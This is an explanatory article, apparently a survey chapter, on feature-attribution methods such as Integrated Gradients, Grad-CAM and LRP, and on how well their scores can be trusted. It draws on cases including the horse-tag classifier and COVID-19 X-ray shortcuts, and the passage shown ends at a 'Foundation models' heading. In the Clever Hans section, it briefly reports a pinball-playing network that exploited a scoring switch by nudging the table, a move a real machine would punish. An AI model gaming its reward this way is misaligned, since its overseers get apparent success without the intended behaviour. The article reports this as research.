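The formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, any black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a network that correctly recognises a killer whale, but the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects black baselines for skin-cancer images because melanomas are often dark, so the lesion would get almost no attribution. The same problem arises with tables of numbers. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, a baseline of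 zero would give it no importance, even though such a level would be fatal.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) observes that a baseline of another colour only moves the blind spot to that colour. A blurred copy of the photograph isn't blind to any single colour, but it gives little weight to smooth areas, where each pixel already resembles its neighbours. Making every pixel as different as possible from the original avoids zero differences, but the result is a kind of negative that still contains plenty of information about the photograph. Random noise has blind spots wherever a random pixel happens to match the real one.

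Expected gradients, which the 2019 paper proposes, uses many real images from the dataset as baselines and averages the results, so no single colour automatically gets a score of zero. It needn't take more computation than Integrated Gradients, because each pass can use a new baseline and a random point on the path. The paper used 200 points for both methods. The scores describe how the photograph differs from the other images in the dataset, so their meaning depends on what the dataset contains. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that no fixed baseline can both suit every input and stay close to realistic data, which seems right for photographs. A developer can still compare maps from two or three baselines and distrust anything that appears in only one.

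### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid single pixels altogether. Their method is for convolutional networks, which pass many small filters over an image. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of numbers, called activations, that record how strongly its pattern appears at each place. The last of these layers detects complex patterns such as parts of objects but still keeps track of where they are. Grad-CAM uses that layer as follows:

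1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the grid Aₖ of each filter k.
2. Work backwards from the label's score y to this layer, and average the gradient over each grid to get one weight per filter, wₖ.
3. Add up the weighted grids and set negative results to zero: map = ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ).
4. Stretch the map to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the correct animal, whereas some pixel-level methods produce nearly identical maps for both. With one guess allowed per image, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object on 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from plain gradients of the same network.

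The map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional grid was 14 by 14, so the map had only 196 values for the whole photograph. It can show that the network relied on the cat but not whether it relied on the stripes or the ears, and a small watermark would be hard to distinguish from whatever is next to it. Step 3 also discards the evidence against the label.

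To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched map by one from guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows stripes and pointed ears. But guided backpropagation is one of the methods that produce nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog, so the fine detail does little to explain why the network preferred one label to the other.

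### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, distributes the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and pass it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

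Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₕ zₕⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j, and ε is a small number that has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by zero. If a unit received 30 from one source and −10 from another and has a relevance of 10, the sources get relevances of 15 and −5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to ε and to the constants that most networks add at each unit. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass.

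Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation of relevance. Many rules satisfy it, so the developer has to choose which to use, much as a user of Integrated Gradients has to choose a baseline. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies one rule to the last layer of its tissue classifier and another to the convolutional layers.

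Ancona and colleagues proved that on networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, the rule above gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it gives zero wherever the gradient is zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that if such a network also has no added constants, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores too. All three methods must then agree, so a developer learns nothing new by finding that they do.

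Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Their example compares ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). Both output 1 for the input (3, 1). If the constants get no share of the relevance, LRP gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Two lenders whose models score every applicant identically could then give the same applicant different reasons. The objection depends on the LRP rule, because both networks get 3 and −1 if the constants do get a share.

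### Tokens in language models

A language model's features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a gradient method scores every number in the list. Adding up each token's scores gives one score per token. The output to explain is usually the logit of the next token, which is the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities.

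*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to models that read both text and images. Its baseline keeps the fixed parts of the prompt but replaces the user's words with a padding token (a filler with no meaning) and the picture with a black image. The paper uses eight steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 originally recommended.

The baseline is harder to defend for text than for loans. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and train on complete text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model never learns to treat a padding token or an embedding of zeros as missing information. The paper's own model instead learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask, which appears throughout training, is a natural baseline.

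Recent papers differ on how much this matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients performs poorly on large language models while needing about 20 times as much computation as the paper's own method. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to steer a model's answers, found Integrated Gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. These results are compatible, since the papers compared Integrated Gradients with different methods for different purposes, and neither shows that its scores are faithful in general. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds an example in which the output is flat along the whole path, so every feature gets a score of zero. This is a limited objection because the output is the same at both ends of that path, which leaves no difference to divide among the features, and another baseline could give different scores.

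Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also need new rules for LRP. Their attention layers compute weights for how much each token draws on the others, then multiply those weights by the tokens' contents. LRP's original rule doesn't cover how to divide relevance between the two factors of a product, or how to pass it through the layers that rescale activations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes rules for both and notes that some early versions skipped other parts of the network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead presents a way to run LRP on the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients, so developers don't have to adapt it to each new architecture.

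Attention weights are not themselves attribution scores, because a token can also affect the output by other routes through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed this out for an older type of model.

Attribution scores for a single output token can also be too vague to explain an error, because much of the prompt may support any sensible continuation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) therefore subtracts the logit of an alternative token from the logit of the wrong one and uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, to divide the difference among the prompt's tokens. The resulting scores show which parts of the prompt favoured the wrong token over the alternative. The paper uses AttnLRP even though it doesn't strictly conserve relevance, because it was more faithful than other methods.

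Long answers are harder to attribute because each new token depends on the tokens the model has already written as well as on the prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention weights to compute separate scores for each generated token, then aggregates them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links every generated token to the earlier ones that influenced it and follows those links back to the prompt. A number in the question can then get credit for a final answer that it affected only through an intermediate step. On two datasets, adding this procedure to five existing attribution methods improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

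## How the methods compare and how far their scores can be trusted

A developer's choice of method depends on what access she has to the model, how much computation she can use and what question she wants to answer. In the table, a run is one evaluation of the model, and a pass is one forward and one backward calculation through a network.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Baseline | Completeness | Typical data | Question it answers |
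|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature replacement | Outputs | n + 1 runs | Yes | No | Tables, image patches | What if this feature alone had the baseline's value? |
| LIME | Outputs | Hundreds to thousands of runs | Not for tables | No | Tables, text, image patches | Which features move the output for inputs near this one? |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | Hundreds to thousands of runs | Yes | Yes | Tables | What is each feature's share of the difference from the baseline, averaged over all orders? |
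| TreeSHAP | The trees | About 0.1 seconds for 1,000 trees | Yes | Yes | Tables | The same, for tree models |
| Gradient | Inside of the network | 1 pass | No | No | Images, text | How fast does the output change with this feature? |
| SmoothGrad | Inside of the network | About 50 passes | No | No | Images | The same, averaged over noisy copies |
| Gradient times input | Inside of the network | 1 pass | Zero, implicitly | Rarely | Images, text | What would the feature contribute if the present rate held all the way from zero? |
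| Integrated Gradients | Inside of the network | 20 to 300 passes, sometimes more | Yes | Yes | Images, text | What does each feature add along a straight path from the baseline? |
| LRP | Inside of the network | 1 pass | No | Approximately | Images, text | How does the output divide when passed back layer by layer? |
| Grad-CAM | Inside of the network | 1 partial pass | No | No | Images | Which regions supported this label? |

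Checking whether a method's scores are faithful is much harder, because nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network. *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), points out that when a saliency map highlights something unexpected, the viewer cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault. She may then reject a good model or trust a bad one. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests.

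### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original at each stage. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

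When researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random values, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when all the weights were random. A developer can't use such maps to find errors, since an untrained network would produce much the same ones.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in the image as evidence for the label.

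When the top layers were randomized, the signs of the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input stopped matching the originals almost at once, but their sizes remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several more layers were randomized. This happens because both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit gets scores of zero whether the network is trained or random, so the digit's shape remains visible.

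Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People tend to accept such pictures as explanations because they expect a classifier to rely on an object's edges.

Passing the tests proves little, since a method that returned fresh random numbers for every model would pass both. Failing them is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. In a modified test where each image contained more than one object but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. With a single object on a plain background, a good map and a bad one may both show the object's outline. The original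 result is still a good reason not to rely on guided backpropagation for ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are unrelated to the model on all images.

### Deleting the important features

A deletion test checks scores against the model's behaviour. The tester removes the features with the largest scores, for example by blacking out pixels, and runs the model again. If the scores are faithful, the output should change more than it would after removing other features.

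In the credit model, removing a feature means giving it the baseline's value. The Shapley values rank missed payments first, then years in job, then income, and removing them in that order raises the applicant's score from 470 to 570, then 610, then 650. The gradient, single-feature replacement and Integrated Gradients all produce the same ranking, so a test that uses only the ranking would give them all the same mark, even though the methods differ on whether income counted against her.

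A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example from a network that looks for security flaws in code. The network scored one piece of code as certain to be vulnerable. Deleting the 20% of words with the largest gradients cut that score by 72%, and so did deleting the top 20% according to Integrated Gradients, although the two methods chose very different words. Deleting 20% at random cut it by 88%. A random choice of words explains nothing, so the fall in the score must have come largely from the damage to the code.

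He and colleagues therefore keep the inputs intact and change the model gradually. In one of their tests, they train an image classifier to give a particular label whenever a small trigger pattern appears, and save copies of the network during training. As the network learns the trigger, a faithful method should mark more of it as important. In one example, the share of the trigger that the gradient marked had a correlation of 0.98 with the network's response, compared with 0.61 for LIME. No method had seemed able to handle complex data in the older deletion tests, but some, including Integrated Gradients, did well in the new ones. A planted trigger is much simpler than most of what a network learns, though, so a method that finds it may still miss subtler features.

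Another solution is to retrain the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which compares models trained with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. The retrained model has learned to predict without those features, so a fall in accuracy shows that they carried information. But this tests a different model from the one that needed explaining. Suppose a lender's records contain both annual and monthly income, and its model uses only the annual figure. A correct attribution gives annual income a large score, yet deleting it wouldn't make a retrained model less accurate, because monthly income contains the same information. Users of a vendor's product also can't run the test, because they can't retrain the model.

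Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that Shapley values are themselves computed by removing features, so a deletion test shares the limitations of the methods it is used to evaluate.

Newer evaluations have not settled which test to use. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, but found no agreed way to choose among them. Haufe and colleagues, in a version revised in April 2026, report that different faithfulness measures rank the same methods differently, which lets the inventor of a method pick a measure that makes it look good. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* had already noted that the methods that fail the randomisation tests do well on other measures.

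Haufe and colleagues prefer to test methods on artificial data, where researchers decide which features are related to the answer. One such dataset adds synthetic lesions to real brain scans. In one controlled study they cite, the methods mostly highlighted visually striking features, whether these were informative, irrelevant or absent during training. Artificial data can show that a method fails, but no benchmark covers every situation in which a developer might use a method.

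### When methods disagree

Without an agreed test, developers often compare several methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most cared about the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all avoided comparing the numerical values, because they knew that a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

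Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so random variation can't explain much of the difference. For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, and even more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad gave practically unrelated scores for individual pixels (0.001).

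Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributed to the output, so a conflict between them need not mean that either is wrong.

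The way people resolve disagreements is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements where it appeared and gradient times input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. A developer who prefers the explanation she expected will tend to discard the one that could have revealed an error. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

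*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of them. Developers would then not have to choose between methods, but two similar explanations can both be misleading.

A single method can also give conflicting results when a lender retrains its model. If income and rent rise and fall together, two models can be equally accurate even if one relies more on income and the other more on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be at once faithful to each model, stable between models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. When one model replaces the other, the ranking must change, misdescribe one of them or leave income and rent unordered.

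### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, for a large group of methods, an attribution score alone cannot support a prediction about what would happen if the feature changed. People often read scores as such predictions. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't valid in general.

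It has three main assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in a given way near the applicant and quite differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

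Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower her score, and someone tries to answer from income's attribution score alone. Call the chance of recognising a rising model the specificity and the chance of recognising a falling one the sensitivity, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that, for any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

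Tossing a coin gets 50% on both, and always answering "rises" gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. "No better than random guessing" means no rule based on the score can guarantee a better combination than these. It does not mean the scores are random or wrong about the difference from the baseline.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but produce the same attributions for her. Take two lenders whose scores depend only on income. The applicant earns 30,000 and the baseline is 50,000. Lender A adds two points for every extra thousand. Lender B takes away two points per thousand between 25,000 and 35,000, then adds points fast enough that someone on 50,000 again scores 40 more than the applicant. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give her income an attribution of −40 in both cases. Yet a raise of 2,000 would gain her four points with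 Lender A and lose her four with Lender B. The general proof does the same for any two local behaviours, adjusting the model far from the applicant until the attributions match. It uses linearity to extend the result to models with other features.

A lender could rule out behaviour as strange as Lender B's by forcing the score to rise with income, but the developer would then know the direction without any attribution. The methods often did poorly on ordinary networks too. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tables, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and asked two questions about 20 examples: whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by varying the feature within 10% of its range. Shapley values and Integrated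 Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The experiments show that using Shapley values for questions other than how to divide up the difference from a baseline is a mistake in practice as well as in theory. They do not show that Shapley values fail at that division, because the questions tested were about small changes, which suit local methods.

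Several narrower questions can still be answered. If the model is linear, every common method gives the right direction. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. For larger changes, a developer can run the model on changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, any noticeable response must cover a range of inputs, and enough random trials will almost certainly land in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response to ten watermark pixels over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Their example assumes a limit on how fast the output changes, a 5% change in the pixels and a response of more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this would not work for a whole photograph. Testing one feature for one applicant takes very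 few runs, so a lender that wants to tell her whether 2,000 more would help should run the model with that amount added.

### Features that help without being informative

A score that correctly describes what the model does can still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose a model predicts z, which is either 1 or −1. Its inputs are x₁ = z + h, where h is noise that is also 1 or −1, and x₂ = h, a separate measurement of the noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals z.

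| z | h | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If all four cases are equally likely, knowing x₂ alone does not help in guessing z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to remove noise from x₁. Its weight of −1 is the same size as the weight of x₁. In the second row, with a baseline of zero for both features, Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values give x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, so they attribute the whole prediction to a feature that carries no information about z on its own. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.5.

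*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a more general version with continuous, correlated noise. Gradients, LIME, both kinds of Shapley value and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem.

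Haufe and colleagues argue that such scores mislead the user. Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a large score for age may conclude that age is a risk factor, or she may know that age isn't one and reject a sound model. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature. Haufe and colleagues therefore want a method to mark a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target. Rudin's proposal to use readable models doesn't avoid the problem, because a doctor can misread the weights of a simple formula in the same way.

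On the other reading, the scores are correct. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and x₂ clearly influences the decision. Changing its recorded value by one changes the output by one. Deleting it reduces accuracy from 100% to 75%, with or without retraining, so x₂ is also important by both kinds of deletion test. Haufe and colleagues grant that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses. They reply that "uses" is unclear here, because if the noise h changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same.

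The second reading fits the purpose of attribution better, since an attribution score describes the model. If a clerk entered x₂ wrongly, the error would change the decision, but the person affected couldn't learn this from a method that gave x₂ a score of zero. The first reading still points to a real danger for developers looking for spurious features, because they can't tell from a large score whether the model is exploiting a hospital's mark or using a measurement to remove noise.

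To tell them apart, the developer needs the training data as well as the model. Wilming and colleagues show that a method called Pattern, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. In the four-row example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A developer can compute both the weight and the covariance for x₂. The weight of −1 shows that the model depends on x₂, even though the covariance of 0 shows that x₂ does not predict z by itself.

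## Finding errors in a model with attributions

A large attribution score on an odd feature gives a developer a reason to be suspicious. It can't settle the matter, because the method may have produced the score by a quirk of its own, or the model may be using the feature harmlessly, as it uses a suppressor variable. Debugging with attributions therefore takes several steps:

1. Choose the cases to explain, such as wrong answers, very confident answers or a whole class of inputs.
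2. Compute the attribution scores.
3. Look for features that should not matter but have large scores, and for features that should matter but have almost none.
4. Turn the suspicion into a claim that could be false, for example that text in the corner makes the model answer "horse".
5. Change only that feature in the input and run the model again.
6. If the output changes as the claim predicts, correct the training data or the model.

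Only the fifth step confirms an error. It needs a control because any edit can disturb a model, as the random deletions by He and colleagues showed.

Whether attributions reveal an error can depend on which predictions the developer explains. Suppose a lender trains a new credit model on its past borrowers, and one of the features is the number of reminder letters each borrower has received. The lender sends reminders only to people who pay late, so this feature predicts default very well in the old records, but its value is zero for every new applicant. Developers call this leakage, meaning that the training data contain information that won't exist when the model has to decide. Shapley values for past borrowers would rank reminder letters among the most important features. If the developer compared a new applicant with a typical new applicant, the Shapley value for letters would be exactly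 zero, because neither has received any. A developer who explained only new applications would therefore miss the leak. To test for it, the developer can set the number of letters to zero for all past borrowers and measure the accuracy again, which gives a better idea of how the model will do on new applicants.

Miscoded data can also show up in the attribution scores. Suppose clerks enter 99 for years in the job when they don't know the true figure. If the refused applicant in the small credit model had this entry, she would score 1,450 instead of 470, and her Shapley value for years in job would be 940. But checking the highest value in each column would find this fault sooner, without any attribution.

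### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

Attribution is more useful for photographs, which have no columns to check. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image as statistics and passes them to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the others, was 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

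The heat maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues made with LRP were very different. The deep network's map for a horse photograph highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector map was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this. As with the newsgroup headers, the flaw was in the test data as well as the training data.

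To check the suspicion, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag into the corner of a photograph of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly detected no horse. The classifier now detected one. The second edit is the stronger evidence. Removing the tag might have damaged the horse photograph in some other way, but it's hard to see why adding the tag to a photograph of a car would make the classifier detect a horse unless it used the tag as evidence for horses.

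*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later found the same reliance on the watermark with a different explanation method, designed to separate systematic patterns in the explanations from random ones. The method also marked the rider, a feature besides the horse that is less clearly wrong for a model to use than the watermark.

The Fisher vector classifier also used clues other than tags, since four-fifths of the horse photographs had none. Many of those came from show-jumping events, and the classifier relied on the hurdles. It recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Whether relying on such clues is an error depends on where somebody plans to use the classifier, because water helps identify boats in holiday photographs but not in a dry dock.

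Researchers call models like this Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. A suspiciously low score for a feature can also expose one. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that heat maps for a network that played a video pinball game better than people do gave the flippers low scores. When they watched the games, they saw that the network nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. On a real pinball machine, this nudging would trigger a tilt and end the turn.

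### Sorting heat maps with SpRAy

Somebody had to look at the right heat map to notice the tag, and nobody can look carefully at thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps so that a developer can look at a few groups instead. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
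3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with few links between them (a technique called spectral clustering).
4. Work out how many groups are clearly separate, and inspect those.

The fourth step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps fall into four well-separated groups, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. A big jump like this, called an eigengap, means the model probably has several distinct ways of reaching the same answer.

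SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector maps for horses into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag. One of these groups contained upright photographs and the other wide ones, probably because shrinking the maps to a common shape moves the tag in the corner to different places.

SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, which had done well on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this padding is usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, so a test supported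 this suspicion too.

SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it is best at finding an artefact that keeps appearing in the same place. A logo that can appear anywhere, or that appears in only a handful of images, may never form a group. A person also has to judge which groups reveal faults, deciding for example that the tag is a fault and the rider perhaps isn't. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how well people do this.

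### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In a medical case from the first year of the pandemic, a test at other hospitals raised the first suspicion, rather than a heat map as in the horse case. Attributions helped explain the failure. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of network that several teams had reported as highly accurate at detecting COVID-19.

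Like those teams, DeGrave and colleagues combined images from separate sources. Their 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital. The 408 positive ones came from a public collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any difference between the sources, however trivial, therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly. For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images, and expected it to contain fewer such differences.

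DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Networks trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from the sources they had trained on, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. They describe the loss for the first dataset as half of the network's performance, which is about right if performance is measured as the AUC above 0.5.

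A drop like this could have innocent causes, so DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals, so the size of the network didn't explain the drop. The two datasets may also have defined COVID-19 differently. The positive images from papers probably showed visible signs of the disease, while many Spanish patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test and may have had clear lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

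DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, with COVID-negative training images as baselines, to find features the model might be wrongly relying on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. They also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which, and arrows that appeared only in the images taken from papers. In one positive image the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places, but the two sources of images differed there because their patients had stood or lain differently.

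DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image and recorded the network's output as log odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50%. The output for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so one small marker raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. The output for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the network also relied on something other than the marker in that image.

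As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's output as much as swapping the marker did, and their p-value implies that only about four raised the negative image's output as much. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in positive images. This raised the output from −11.24 to −4.77, more than almost all random patches did, but the network still gave the image a less than 1% probability of being positive.

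The researchers found more features that the classifier might be using by training a pair of image-generating networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed markers and altered the edges of the image. These changes show how the two sources of X-rays differ, which isn't necessarily what the classifier uses. The classifier gave most of the altered images the opposite label, so it must use at least one of the changed features, but only editing one feature at a time can show which.

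A test at a new hospital may not be enough to make heat maps unnecessary. DeGrave and colleagues show that some shortcuts work at several hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either can be related to COVID-19 without being a sign of it. The difference in patients' position also carried over from one dataset to the other. Shortcuts may therefore account for part of even the 0.76, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of the disease.

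A heat map can't show a developer that a model relies on a property of the whole image, such as sharpness, because the property has no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, another popular collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. The paper instead uses "detectives", classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. If a sharpness detective can separate positive from negative images better than chance, any other model trained on those images could use sharpness too. The detectives found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had put together.

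Better data is usually the best fix for this kind of error. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing all the images the way the hospital will when it uses the model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large image collections before training and picks out images for a person to review. If new data isn't available, developers can try to train the model to ignore the feature, or remove its influence afterwards.

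### Foundation models

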